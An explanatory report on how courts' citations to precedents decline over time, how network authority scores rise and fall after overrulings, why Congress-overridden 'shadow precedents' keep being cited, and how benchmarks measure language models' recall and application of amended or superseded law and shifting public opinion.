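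It is hard to predict which decisions will last. The Jotwell review gives an example from 1985, when the Supreme Court decided both *United States v. Riverside Bayview Homes*, which the justices still cited, and *Cornelius v. Nutt*, which they did not. Black and Spriggs tested several possible explanations for such differences. The political distance between the Court that made a decision and the Court that later considered citing it had almost no effect on the rate. Whether a decision concerned the Constitution or a statute also made very little difference, even though the Supreme Court says it holds less firmly to its constitutional precedents.

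Only a precedent's citation history noticeably affected how fast citations to it declined. They fell more slowly if the Court had interpreted the decision often, or if it was central to the network of cases that cite one another. This advantage mostly disappeared after about ten years.

### Later counts in federal and state courts

Rosenthal and Yoon (2020), in *The Salience and Longevity of Judicial Precedent*, counted how often all federal courts, including trial courts, cited 7,225 Supreme Court decisions in the twenty years after each was decided. On average, about 40% of a decision's citations in that period came in the second decade. A constant decline of about 4% a year would produce this split, which seems to contradict the faster decline in the table above.

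But Rosenthal and Yoon used raw counts, and federal courts handled many more cases over time. If courts wrote 4% more opinions every year, a 4% yearly fall in total citations would mean the average opinion's chance of citing the precedent was falling by about 8% a year. Their figures also vary with the date of the decision. The second decade's share was 44% for decisions from 1954, 28% for those from 1970, and 39% for those from 1998, so a half-life from one period may be wrong for another. The share differed little between areas of law, although some areas attracted far more citations than others.

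Citations by state supreme courts decline in a more regular pattern. For *Decay of Precedents in State Supreme Courts*, Chang and Miller (2024) collected 114,777 citations that courts in 48 states made in 2003 and 102,555 that they made in 2019. The analysis went back a hundred years from each date. In both years, the number of citations fell by a roughly constant percentage with each additional year of a precedent's age. This pattern accounted for 96.6% of the variation in the logarithm of citations per opinion written for 2003 and 98.2% for 2019.

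Despite the close fit over a hundred years, citations could still fall somewhat more steeply than the curve at the start. State courts' citations to the US Supreme Court also varied considerably more around the curve than their citations to other courts. Chang and Miller do not know why the decline is so regular. They also report an older finding by the legal scholar John Henry Merryman that the California Supreme Court's chance of citing one of its own decisions halved about every seven years, a rate of 9.9% a year.

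In the state data, the age of cited cases differs clearly between fields of law. After allowing for the state and some other features of the citing case, Chang and Miller found that cited cases were about 20% older in disputes over trusts and estates than in constitutional disputes, but 22% younger in family law, 24% younger in criminal law and 28% younger in death penalty cases. They suggest that the law itself may change at different speeds in these fields.

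The age, sex, ethnicity and party of state judges had almost no consistent relationship with the age of the cases they cited. This fits the weak effect of ideology at the Supreme Court and an early test by Landes and Posner of whether citation ages merely reflect some judges' taste for citing many cases. When appeals opinions cited ten Supreme Court decisions instead of the average 4.6, the cases they cited were only about seven months older on average.

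Chang and Miller also followed 7,197 state supreme court decisions from 2003 until September 2018. About 60% were first cited within a year, but 10% were never cited, and a decision not cited in its first seven years was unlikely ever to be. Most of the uncited decisions were probably never overruled, since a court that overrules a decision normally cites it.

### Whether a less-cited precedent is less valid

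Using their 1976 model, Landes and Posner estimated that only 28% of the civil rights precedents that the courts of appeals had created since 1952 "survived" into 1974. They applied the 33.1% depreciation rate to the number of opinions written in each year and did not check whether the decisions were still good law, so "survived" does not imply that judges had thrown out the other 72%.

Citations to precedents fall much faster than courts formally reject them. The Supreme Court overruled 154 of its own decisions between 1946 and 1992, or about three a term, according to a count cited by Spriggs and Hansford. It issued more than a hundred decisions in an average term between 1946 and 2004. Overruling is therefore far too rare to explain an 81% fall in citations within 19 years, though the Court also narrows precedents and Congress overrides some.

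A precedent may lose citations because it has settled a question so well that nobody argues about it anymore. Suppose a state's highest court rules that landlords must return deposits within thirty days, and landlords start doing so. Few tenants then have a reason to sue, so courts rarely need to cite the ruling, although it governs thousands of tenancies. Landes and Posner call an extreme case a "superprecedent" and think such cases are rare, because a very specific ruling controls too few situations to be so important, while a general one leaves too many details open to prevent litigation. But the deposit ruling is both specific and widely applicable, so their argument does not rule out many less extreme cases. Even when disputes do arise, they may produce no citations because people settle them or trial judges decide them without publishing an opinion.

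A later case can also take over an older one's citations. If a court restates a 1985 rule in 2005 and applies it to more modern facts, lawyers will probably cite the 2005 decision instead. Citations to the 1985 case then fall even though the rule is the same, which conflicts with the assumption that citations are proportional to surviving precedents. The state data contain some indirect evidence of this shift to later cases. Cases that judges examined in depth were much more recent than cases they merely mentioned. Chang and Miller interpret this to mean that judges spend more time on recent cases because the law has not yet fully absorbed them.

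Sometimes citations decline because the disputes a precedent covers stop arising. The decision about the two wagons may still be correct, and a court could apply it tomorrow if two wagons collided. Landes and Posner mention that old precedents about impeachment and executive privilege (a president's claim to keep communications secret) suddenly became valuable again during the controversies of the 1970s. If those precedents had lost their validity, a new decision would have been needed to restore them.

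Academic journals have similar citation patterns. Landes and Posner report that half of the citations in physics and biomedical journals were to work less than about four years old, close to the 4.3 years for appeals courts citing courts other than the Supreme Court. Researchers cite newer work that builds on older results, so citations can be very recent even where much of the older work remains correct. The comparison is imperfect because scholars often cite a paper to give credit, while judges cite a case as authority.

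Changes in the law must account for some of the decline in citations, and the differences between fields in the state data fit that explanation. But none of these studies separates legal change from the other causes, so a depreciation rate of 4.2% does not mean that 4.2% of legal rules change each year. The rate could easily overstate legal change, since many valid rules lose citations, though it could also understate it in a particular field, because judges may keep citing a case after its rule has become narrower or invalid.

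A simple count of citations to *Bivens* would include every judgment that refuses to apply it. *Measuring Precedent in a Judicial Hierarchy* notes that some citations are negative and others incidental, and that several well-known measures count all types together. These include measures based on a case's position in the citation network, such as authority scores, which give more weight to citations from well-grounded cases.

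## A precedent's authority before and after it is overruled

Researchers calculate authority scores from a citation network, in which each decision is a point and each citation is an arrow from the later decision to the earlier one. *Large-scale structure of time evolving citation networks* (Leicht, Clarkson and colleagues, 2007) points out that such a network can only grow. People delete web pages and change links, but nobody removes a citation from a published judgment. When a court overrules a decision, the earlier citations to it remain, and the overruling opinion normally adds another.

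### Hubs and authorities

A simple citation count gives a mention in an obscure dispute the same weight as a mention in a landmark case. To give the landmark more weight, Fowler, Johnson and colleagues (2007), in *Network Analysis and the Law*, used a method that the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg had developed for internet search. It gives every case an authority score and a hub score. A case has a high authority score if cases with high hub scores cite it, and a high hub score if it cites cases with high authority scores. A high hub score therefore indicates that a decision is firmly grounded in important precedents.

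Each score depends on the other, so the calculation starts from a guess and repeats two steps until the numbers settle:

1. authority score of a case = sum of the hub scores of the cases that cite it
2. hub score of a case = sum of the authority scores of the cases it cites

Fowler and colleagues illustrate this with five Supreme Court decisions on abortion: *Roe*, *Akron*, *Thornburgh*, *Webster* and *Casey*. Each decision cites all the earlier ones. Suppose every case starts with a hub score of 1. Four cases cite *Roe*, so its authority score is 4, and *Akron* gets 3, *Thornburgh* 2, *Webster* 1 and *Casey* 0. *Casey* cites the other four, so its new hub score is the sum of their authority scores, 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10. *Webster* gets 4 + 3 + 2 = 9, *Thornburgh* 4 + 3 = 7, *Akron* 4, and *Roe* 0. In the second round, *Roe*'s authority score is the sum of the new hub scores of the four cases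 that cite it, 4 + 7 + 9 + 10 = 30.

The numbers would grow without limit, so researchers rescale them to make the squares of all the authority scores add up to 1, and do the same for the hub scores. After two rounds, the authority scores are already within 0.01 of their final values:

| Case | Authority, round 1 | Hub, round 1 | Authority, round 2 | Round 2 rescaled | Final authority | Final hub |
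|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Roe* (1973) | 4 | 0 | 30 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0 |
| *Akron* (1983) | 3 | 4 | 26 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| *Thornburgh* (1986) | 2 | 7 | 19 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| *Webster* (1989) | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| *Casey* (1992) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |

*Casey* has no authority here only because it is the newest of the five cases. It overruled parts of *Akron* and *Thornburgh*, but its citations raise the authority scores of both. Half of *Thornburgh*'s score in the first round comes from *Casey*.

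### How authority rises and falls

Fowler and Jeon (2008), in *The authority of Supreme Court precedent*, applied the method to all 30,288 majority opinions in the Court's official reports up to 2002, which contain 220,500 citations to one another. The scores agree well with expert opinion. Fowler and Jeon estimate that a case at the 95th percentile of authority was 123 times as likely to appear on a published list of important cases as one at the 5th percentile. The free-speech case *Speiser v. Randall* (1958) had one of the ten highest authority scores in the network of cases up to 1979, although a leading guide to the Court omitted it that year and first listed it as important in the 1997 edition.

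Fowler and Jeon recalculated the scores for every year from the opinions that existed by then. On average, a case's authority rose for about 25 years and then slowly fell.

| | Cases on an expert list | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to peak | 25.5 years | 27.2 years |
| Average score at peak | 0.029 | 0.004 |
| Fall 5 years after the peak | 17.4% | 25.2% |
| Fall 10 years after the peak | 26.5% | 36.4% |
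| Fall 20 years after the peak | 40.0% | 54.3% |
| Fall 30 years after the peak | 53.4% | 68.8% |

The cases in the first column come from two expert lists, dated 1999 and 2005. The compilers may have chosen some cases because they had stayed influential, which would explain part of the difference between the columns. Fowler and colleagues warn that the size of these scores depends on an arbitrary scale, and prefer to use each case's rank. The percentages are therefore only a rough guide to how fast authority declines.

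A precedent's authority score rises for 25 years, even though the number of citations it receives each year starts falling within the first few, because the score depends on all the citations it has received so far. Leicht and colleagues list the citations to one Supreme Court opinion from 1900. It received eight by the end of 1902 and never more than two in any later year, but its total rose to 12 by 1910 and 18 by 1947.

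A case's citation total can only grow, but its authority eventually falls because scores are rescaled, so a case loses authority when other cases gain it faster. Suppose a decision receives ten citations in its first year and 8% fewer each year after that, while the number of citations in the whole network grows by 1.5% a year. The decision's share of all citations rises until about its 23rd year, when it has a total of about 107 and is receiving fewer than two a year. After that, its share falls. Real authority scores also depend on which cases do the citing, but for the same reason they can peak decades after yearly citations do.

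A precedent can lose authority without anyone rejecting it, because the Court has become busy with other subjects. Fowler and Jeon found that the leading commerce cases declined in authority almost in unison as civil liberties cases rose. Leicht and colleagues used a statistical method to sort the Court's opinions into two groups according to when later opinions cited them. One group contained almost every opinion from before 1937, and the other contained almost every later opinion. The division coincides with a constitutional crisis, after which the Court became much more willing to accept economic regulation. The citations to the older group also came mostly from before 1937, so those opinions form a large body of law that mostly cited itself and that later justices largely stopped using.

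### What happens when the Court overrules a case

The Court tends to overrule prominent cases. Overruled cases had an average authority score of 0.016 in the year they were overruled, compared with 0.004 for other cases. Fowler and Jeon had expected this, since a rarely cited decision has little influence on later cases and needs less revision. The rules that the Court formally abandons probably also appear in more text than most precedents do.

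For about ten years after an overruling, the overruled cases still had a higher average authority score than the cases that had overruled them. The overruled cases then began to lose authority, while the overruling cases continued to gain it until 30 or 40 years after the change. Fowler and Jeon think the Court probably kept citing both cases together as it applied the new standard to further disputes.

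An opinion that overrules a precedent tends to discuss a lot of older law. Such opinions had hub scores about five times as high as those of other opinions, though the gap shrank considerably once Fowler and Jeon controlled for the year and for features of the overruled case. The more authority the old case had, the more firmly the justices grounded their decision to overrule it in other precedents.

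Citations to a precedent can increase shortly before the Supreme Court replaces the standard it set. *Brown v. Mississippi* (1936) barred confessions the police had obtained by torture, but gave little guidance on milder pressure. It gained authority as the Court heard more confession cases in the years before *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), which set a much clearer rule on police questioning. Justices then relied on *Miranda*, and *Brown*'s authority declined. Someone judging by citations alone just before 1966 would have thought *Brown* was becoming more secure.

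### Marking the negative citations

Fowler and Jeon counted every citation as a sign of importance, even when the citing decision overruled the cited one. In *Signed Networks for the US Supreme Court Overturning its Prior Decisions*, Doreian and Mrvar (2019) used the same data to build a signed network, in which each link is positive or negative. They marked the links between overruling and overruled decisions as negative. They found 379 such pairs up to 2005, and in 87% of them the Court had overruled the earlier decision completely.

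Doreian and Mrvar then looked for groups of three decisions whose links seemed inconsistent, such as a later opinion that cites both an overruled case and the case that overruled it. They found 4,224, compared with about 2,700 when they assigned the negative marks at random. They consider this troubling and suggest that the Court's respect for precedent may be a "convenient fiction".

The count is weak evidence for that. Because they marked only the overruling links as negative, every other citation counts as positive, even one in which a justice mentions an overruled case to explain that it is no longer good law. Some of the other groups also look harmless, since the Court can overrule a decision and still rely on an older precedent that the decision had cited. The study does show that the Court's opinions continue to cite decisions it has completely overruled. To find out why, researchers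 would have to record how each citation treats the earlier case. *Case law retrieval* (2022), a survey of legal search methods, recommends the same for systems that use citations to rank their results.

### Precedents that a statute has displaced

Lower courts respond quickly when the Supreme Court overrules a decision, but much less when Congress does the equivalent by amending the statute. Broughman and Widiss (2017), in *After the Override*, compared Supreme Court decisions that the Court had later overruled with decisions that Congress had overridden. A control group contained decisions of similar age and subject that neither had rejected. Widiss (2020), in *Communication Breakdown*, describes how they did it. They took citations from Shepard's, a service that records how later courts treat each case, generally from five years before the change to ten years after it. For each year they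 calculated:

net citations = positive and neutral citations − negative citations

The ratio is a decision's net citations in a year divided by its yearly average before the change. If a decision used to average 60 net citations a year, and courts now cite it 40 times neutrally and 10 times negatively, its ratio is (40 − 10)/60, or 0.5.

This ratio dropped rapidly after an overruling, but after an override by Congress it followed almost the same gradual decline as in the control group. Ten years later, courts still widely cited most of the overridden decisions as controlling law. Broughman and Widiss call these decisions shadow precedents.

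The rapid drop after an overruling doesn't necessarily contradict Fowler and Jeon's finding that authority doesn't fall at once, because an opinion that cites a case as overruled lowers the case's net citations but raises its authority score. Broughman and Widiss also counted citations by lower courts, which must follow the Supreme Court's new rule.

Courts can have good reasons to cite a decision that Congress has overridden. The new statute may reject only part of the decision, and statutes usually leave the old rule in place for disputes about earlier events. Broughman and Widiss therefore excluded the year of the change and the next two years, and compared overrides and overrulings that rejected the earlier decision to a similar extent. For a random subset, they also counted only citations to the points of law that the change had displaced. Citations to overruled decisions still fell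 considerably more than citations to overridden ones. These counts cannot show that any particular citation was a mistake, but valid uses of old law probably do not explain the whole difference.

Part of the reason may be the research services that lawyers and judges use to check whether a case is still good law. According to Widiss, Westlaw and Lexis base their warnings almost entirely on later judgments, so an overridden decision usually gets no warning until a judge points out the new statute, which takes more than four years on average. Only about 20% of overridden Supreme Court decisions get a red flag, Westlaw's most serious warning, because it requires the Supreme Court to acknowledge the change.

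Broughman and Widiss found that citations to the Court's decisions fell faster when Congress had called the decision wrong than when it had merely updated or clarified the law. If judges were deliberately resisting Congress, the opposite should be true. Overrides that called a decision wrong probably got more publicity, and many of the decisions they overrode received a warning within a few months. Continued citations therefore seem better explained by lack of information, or uncertainty about what the new statute covers, than by resistance.

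Judges make mistakes even after a well-publicised change in the law. In 2008, Congress amended the Americans with Disabilities Act to reject the Supreme Court's narrow definition of disability. Citations to the old decisions dropped quickly, but Widiss found judges still applying the old standards several years later to events that the amended statute governed. Some did not mention the amendment. Others mentioned it but wrongly held that the relevant part of the old test had survived, or followed lower-court decisions that depended on that test. Other courts then cited some of the mistaken opinions as precedent.

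### Courts outside the United States

Some courts leave few negative citations to count when they depart from their earlier judgments. *The CJEU & SCOTUS* (2017) reports that the Court of Justice of the European Union has openly overruled its earlier judgments in only a few well-known cases. One scholar found no express overruling in 52 judgments that its Grand Chamber, a large panel of judges, gave in 2010. Critics also complain that the Court rarely distinguishes related cases, which makes it hard to tell how much authority an old judgment still has.

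The Court of Justice also repeats arguments from earlier judgments without citing them. *Giving every case its (legal) due* proposes a way to find these repetitions by comparing the wording of individual paragraphs. If the Court later abandons an argument and names only the original judgment, no citation will lead readers from that judgment to the paragraphs that repeat its reasoning.

In civil-law systems, judgments often cite mainly legislation rather than one another. *Automatic Construction of a Legal Citation Graph* (2026) describes this pattern in 100 million Ukrainian court decisions. If the legislature amends an article of a code but keeps its number, judgments from before and after the amendment may contain identical citations to different rules. A reader would need the dates to know which version each judge applied.

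Brazil adopted binding precedents in a 2004 reform so that fewer repetitive disputes would reach its Supreme Court. The Court issues each one as a short rule that lower courts and officials must follow. One allows handcuffs only when the police expect some risk. Lawyers expected courts to cite a new rule often at first and much less once the question was settled. Tinarrage, Ennes and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical analysis of binding precedent efficiency in Brazilian Supreme Court*, examined five of these rules in decisions up to 2018 and found that citations kept rising. They found no single cause for the rise, and because they had chosen heavily cited rules, others may behave differently. The handcuff rule may keep producing disputes because people can argue about the risk in every arrest.

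### Why text lags behind the law

After a court overrules a precedent, documents that apply the old rule can outnumber documents about the new one for many years. Suppose a rule was in force for forty years, and judges and commentators wrote 500 documents a year that applied it. A court then overrules it, and they write 2,000 documents about the new rule in the following year. If a model's training data ends with that year, it would contain ten times as many documents that apply the old rule as documents about the new one. If people then wrote 1,000 documents a year about the new rule, the two totals would be equal only after another eighteen years.

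Many of the new documents also describe the old rule to explain what has changed. A model may still give the new answer, because one clear statement that a court has overruled a case may influence the model more than many routine applications of that case, and developers can give recent text more weight in training.

Giving recent text extra weight would help less with shadow precedents, because some recent judgments still apply the displaced rule. Warnings from the research services may also come too late. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was retired 22 months after the end of its most reliable knowledge, less than half the average wait for a first warning. If Congress overrides a precedent shortly before a model's cutoff, the developer may train, release and retire the model before Westlaw or Lexis marks the old decision.

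## What language models know of superseded law

Researchers have tested whether models trained on a mixture of old and new law can recall a legal change from memory, find it in a judgment they are given, and apply the current rule to a set of facts. A model can do well on one of these tasks and badly on another.

### The date a model's knowledge reflects

A developer's stated cutoff is only a rough guide to what a model knows. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from the effective cutoff, the date that a model's knowledge of a particular source reflects. The paper reports that the two dates often differ drastically, and that sources in the same training data can have different effective cutoffs. If a developer gathers text until June 2025, but most copies of a state's tax code in that text date from 2022, the model's effective cutoff for the tax code is 2022.

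Researchers can estimate this date without seeing the training data. According to *FinCutBench* (2026), Cheng and colleagues collected old versions of Wikipedia articles and news month by month and measured how well the model predicted each text. Models usually predict text better if they trained on it, so a change in this measure from one month to the next suggests when their knowledge of that source ends.

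Another way to estimate when a model's knowledge ends is to ask it about dated events. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), Grok-4 answered questions well about events from the start of 2021 to late 2024. After that its answers got worse and it refused far more questions, so its knowledge probably ended around then. Some developers don't state a cutoff date to compare with such results. GPT-5 has a stated cutoff of September 2024, according to *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), but DeepSeek-V3.2 has none.

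### Recalling changes from memory

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models from 2023 more than 800,000 questions about American federal cases. On questions with a known answer, GPT-4 made false statements 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%.

One question asked for the year in which the Supreme Court explicitly overruled a given decision. It covered 279 decisions, and only the exact year counted as correct. Because the overruling was mentioned in the question, a correct answer does not show that the model would have warned a user who relied on the case. A model that was wrong by one year might still have given that warning.

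Dahl and colleagues also asked models when the Court had overruled decisions that it had never overruled. A model passed if it did not give a year. Models often accepted the false premise, more often than when asked about dissents that judges had not written. Llama 2 rejected most false premises, but often by answering that a real case or judge did not exist. Accepting a false overruling is the opposite of applying a stale norm, because the model treats a rule that still holds as overruled.

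The models made the most errors on the Supreme Court's oldest and newest decisions, and the fewest on those from 1953 to 1969. These results cover all the questions about the Court's cases, not only those about overruling. Dahl and colleagues concluded that a model's best knowledge may lag several years behind current doctrine. Such a lag could arise because commentary on a new judgment accumulates slowly, and because a model's effective training cutoff is earlier than its stated one.

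The best current models invent far fewer sources, at least when they cite statutes. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on 500 questions from decided Thai cases. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 statute sections from memory without inventing any. Its answers scored 7.40 out of 10 on the Thai bar examiners' scale, although about 71% of the cases depended on at least one section that the legislature had since amended or repealed. Smaller models varied widely, and one invented 53% of its citations.

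Language models are still very poor at recalling American case citations. In *LegalCiteBench* (2026), by Chen, Yin and Zhou, none of 21 models scored above 7 out of 100 when asked to list from memory the authorities a court had cited.

A model can also name a real statute but give the wrong version of it. In *LexKairos*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the name of a Chinese statute and a date, and asked which version was in force. Gemini 3 Flash did best on these 452 questions, scoring 60.6% with extended reasoning (working through a problem before answering). On average, 85% of the errors named the right statute with the wrong version label.

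Extended reasoning helped much more when the question supplied the version of the law and asked only whether it was in force on a given date than when the model had to name the version itself. GPT-5.4 improved from 66.9% to 90.8% on the first task but fell from 60.0% to 58.6% on the second. A model given the version can recall its dates and compare them with the date in the question, but reasoning is less useful if the model cannot recall which versions exist.

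These scores do not show how many of the errors were outdated answers. Nicolaysen (2026), in *norregel*, asked models for figures in Norwegian law, such as tax rates and age limits, as of a stated date, and counted a wrong answer as outdated if it matched an earlier value of the same provision. The table shows results for four of the models on the main set of 880 questions, which they answered without a search tool.

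| Model | Correct | Outdated | Otherwise wrong | No usable number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.7% | 6.5% | 46.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.9% | 11.2% | 44.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.1% | 8.8% | 37.3% | 8.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.7% | 5.5% | 81.6% | 1.2% |

For every outdated answer, Opus 5.5 gave about seven that were wrong in some other way. Most of the wrong figures appeared nowhere in the provision's recorded history, although some may have been in force before the records began. The outdated share could also be too low, because in 219 of the 880 questions the previous value was the same as the correct one, so an outdated answer would have looked correct. The outdated figures that Opus 5.5 gave were typically only a year old.

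Nicolaysen expected models to give more outdated answers about figures that took effect after their cutoff. Across five models, the share of usable answers that were outdated was 17.8 percentage points higher for these figures than for older ones. But provisions with recent changes also had more past values, so a random guess was more likely to match one of them. When Nicolaysen counted an answer as outdated only if it matched the most recent different value, the gap shrank to 3.9 points, with a 95% interval from −3.6 to 12.7. Only 115 usable answers concerned figures from after the cutoff, and Nicolaysen does not consider the effect robust.

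Models also differ in whether they guess. Opus 4.5 gave no usable number for 30 of the 36 questions about changes after its cutoff, compared with 39 of the 531 about earlier changes. Opus 4.6, the next version, gave a number for 35 of the same 36. The scoring does not separate refusals from badly formatted answers, but the much higher rate after the cutoff suggests that Opus 4.5 mostly declined to guess. Users who had learned to treat such refusals as a warning would lose it when they switched to Opus 4.6.

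Outside law, *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared six small models on 3,511 questions each. Llama 2, which had the earliest training cutoff, gave the most outdated answers and the most invented ones, partly because more of the years in the questions fell after its cutoff.

### Reading a judgment that overrules another

A model that recalls cases poorly might still recognise an overruling in a judgment that a user supplies. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested this on 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases, each made up of an overruling decision and the case or cases it overruled. The dataset includes only pairs in which a majority of the justices explicitly said they were overruling the earlier decision.

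Zhang and colleagues gave five models the full text of each overruling decision, including any dissents. The median length was about 17,600 words. The models had three tasks:

1. Name the case or cases that the decision overruled. An answer counted only if it named all of them.
2. Say whether the decision overruled a named earlier case. The options were "true", "false" and "unknown", and the correct answer was always "true".
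3. Say whether the earlier case overruled the later one. The correct answer was always "false".

| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the reversed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3 | 2.1% | 1.3% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8% | 11.9% | 91.9% |

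These scores measure reading more than memory, because the answer was in the supplied text. Some models named only one of several overruled cases, and others picked a case that the opinion only mentioned. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered that *Garland v. Washington*, decided in 1914, had overruled a 1925 case.

The two true-or-false tasks are weak tests of understanding. A model could have scored 100% on the second task by agreeing with every claim and 100% on the third by rejecting every claim. Models could also reject the reversed claims just by comparing the years. Caution affected the scores too. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" to 131 of the 236 true claims, although it could name the overruled case in 73% of the pairs. GPT-5 answered "unknown" only three times, but it wrongly denied 55 overrulings.

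On the naming task, GPT-5 scored 82% for overrulings since 1954, 54% for those from 1882 to 1953, and 35% for earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to older legal language and mostly modern training data. Memorized training data may also have helped with famous modern cases, even though the models were given the opinion. The oldest group contains only 17 pairs. GPT-5's drop is still large enough to take seriously, but Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 75% to 65%, and two more correct answers in the oldest group would have removed that difference.

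A more realistic test would mix overrulings with decisions that only criticise or distinguish an earlier case, as *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) does with 239 pairs of American cases. Models received only the paragraphs in which the later decision discusses the earlier one, and had to choose among five categories: invalidated, criticised or questioned, limited or distinguished, subject to conflicting authority, and neutral. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 79.1%. But "limited or distinguished" was an acceptable answer for 156 of the pairs, so a program that always gave it would have scored about 65%.

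Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 21 of the 30 invalidated precedents. It recognised only five of the ten neutral citations, all of which a commercial research service had wrongly marked as negative. A lawyer who used it as the only check would therefore sometimes rely on invalid cases or give up good ones.

All the models in these two studies date from 2025, and current ones probably read better. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues supplied the relevant Thai statute sections, the 13 models available only through their developers' services reached the court's verdict in 72% to 92% of their answers. But the statutory texts were short, and the models did not have to find an overruling in a long opinion.

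### Applying the rule in force

A user with a legal problem usually describes some facts and asks what follows from them. The model has to work out which version of the law applies. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) used an AI model to help write such questions about German statutes for *Asking For An Old Friend*, and legal experts accepted 312 of the 697 drafts.

Of these, 115 depend on amendments that took effect after 1 November 2024. In one example, a landlord gives notice in February 2025, and the tenant objects by email. Until the end of 2024 the objection had to be in writing and signed, but since 1 January 2025 an email has been enough. A model that applies the old rule would wrongly tell the tenant that the objection is invalid.

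Prior and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose training data ends before the amendments. They compared the models' answers when unaided, when using web search, and when using a database of statutes that returned only the versions valid on the date in the question. The table shows how often another AI model gave the answers full marks for the outcome and for the version of the law. The database figures come from the variant that searched for passages with a similar meaning.

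| Source of the law | GPT-5.1: outcome | GPT-5.1: version | Sonnet 3.7: outcome | Sonnet 3.7: version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 40.0% | 13.9% | 24.3% | 5.2% |
| Web search | 47.0% | 16.5% | 63.5% | 55.7% |
| Database filtered by date | 83.5% | 74.8% | 87.0% | 70.4% |

Answering from memory, neither model received full marks for its legal reasoning on any of the 115 questions. Many questions had only two possible outcomes, so some of the correct outcomes were probably lucky guesses. The instructions may also have lowered the scores from memory, because they told the models to rely only on supplied legal texts and to decline if the information was insufficient. Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 times, but GPT-5.1 never did, so it gave many confident answers under the old law.

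Models released since then have newer training data, which probably includes the 2025 tenancy rule. That data still lacks amendments made after their own cutoffs, so these models can give outdated answers about the law even if they rarely invent citations.

The other 197 questions describe older events that an earlier version of the law still governs. In one, a police officer orders a blood test in March 2017 without asking a judge, a few months before an amendment allowed this for certain traffic offences. Web search was less dependable for these questions. On those about a single provision, it raised Claude Opus 4.5's rate of correct outcomes from 35% to 64%, but GPT-5.2's fell from 50% to 47%. With web search, models also did clearly better on events since late 2014 than on earlier ones, probably because search engines favour current versions of statutes.

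Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured the effect of changing only the version of the law that a model is given. They gave 13 models with downloadable weights the correct Thai statute sections for each case, once as they stood on the day of the decision and once as they stand today. In one case, a woman had died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a payment from the social security fund. The law at the time of the decision did not entitle siblings to the payment, but a 2015 amendment added them. A model given today's text awarded the sister the money, contrary to the court's ruling.

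When an amendment had changed the rule that the case depended on, reading the current text lowered the average score by 0.45 points out of 10. If only the wording had changed, the score did not fall. When the legislature had repealed the section, leaving no current text to supply, the score fell by 0.79 points. These losses are modest, partly because the models often answered poorly even with the right text, and none averaged more than 5.8.

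The length of an amendment did not reliably indicate its effect. In the Bankruptcy Act, the legislature replaced "the two preceding sections" with "Section 115", which removed a protection for some good-faith buyers. Models that read the wrong version still cited almost the same section numbers as before, so a test that checks only the numbers would miss most of these errors.

With a tool that searched the Thai law in force on the date of each case, 27 of the 33 models improved and six got worse, including four that never used the tool. Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 7.40 to 7.78, the highest score, and the five best models came within 0.4 points of their scores with the correct sections supplied. The best current models therefore lose few points when they have to search a well-kept, dated collection, but they still do not always find the right sections. On a measure of how closely a model's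 citations match the court's, where 1 is a perfect match, the 13 models available only through their developers' services scored 0.46 to 0.66 with the tool and 0.86 to 0.92 with the sections supplied. They may do worse on the open web, where Prior and colleagues found the older models unreliable.

Commercial products similarly combine a model with a legal database. Nicolaysen cites an evaluation of AI legal research tools, published in 2025 by Magesh and colleagues, which found that the providers' claims about hallucinations, or invented content, were overstated. Newer versions may perform differently.

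All these benchmarks use direct legal questions, so none of them would detect a model that applies the old sales tax rule when it builds an online shop.

Most legal benchmarks cannot detect an outdated answer. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 of them from 19 jurisdictions and found that nine recorded which version of a statute an answer relied on, but none graded models on the version. Their own earlier benchmark used Thai statutes as they stood in 2024. Two years later, 2.3% of its citations no longer matched the law, including the section on the minimum age for marriage, which the legislature had amended in 2025.

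## What models retain of older moral and social norms

The closest equivalent to a dated statute for moral and social norms is a public opinion survey that has repeated the same question for decades.

### How fast opinion moves

The polling company Gallup has asked Americans about the death penalty since the 1930s, about marriage between Black and white people since 1958, and about same-sex marriage since 1996. The last column shows the average change in percentage points per year.

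| Opinion | Earlier figure | Later figure | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriages should be legally valid | 27% (1996) | 71% (2022) | +1.7 |
| Same-sex marriages should be legally valid | 71% (2022) | 68% (2025) | −1.0 |
| Approve of marriage between Black and white people | 4% (1958) | 94% (2021) | +1.4 |
| Favour the death penalty for murder | 68% (1953) | 42% (1966) | −2.0 |
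| Favour the death penalty for murder | 42% (1966) | 80% (1994) | +1.4 |
| Favour the death penalty for murder | 80% (1994) | 52% (2025) | −0.9 |

Public opinion on the death penalty in 2025 was closer to opinion in 1966 than in 1994. Newer text therefore does not always bring a model closer to present opinion.

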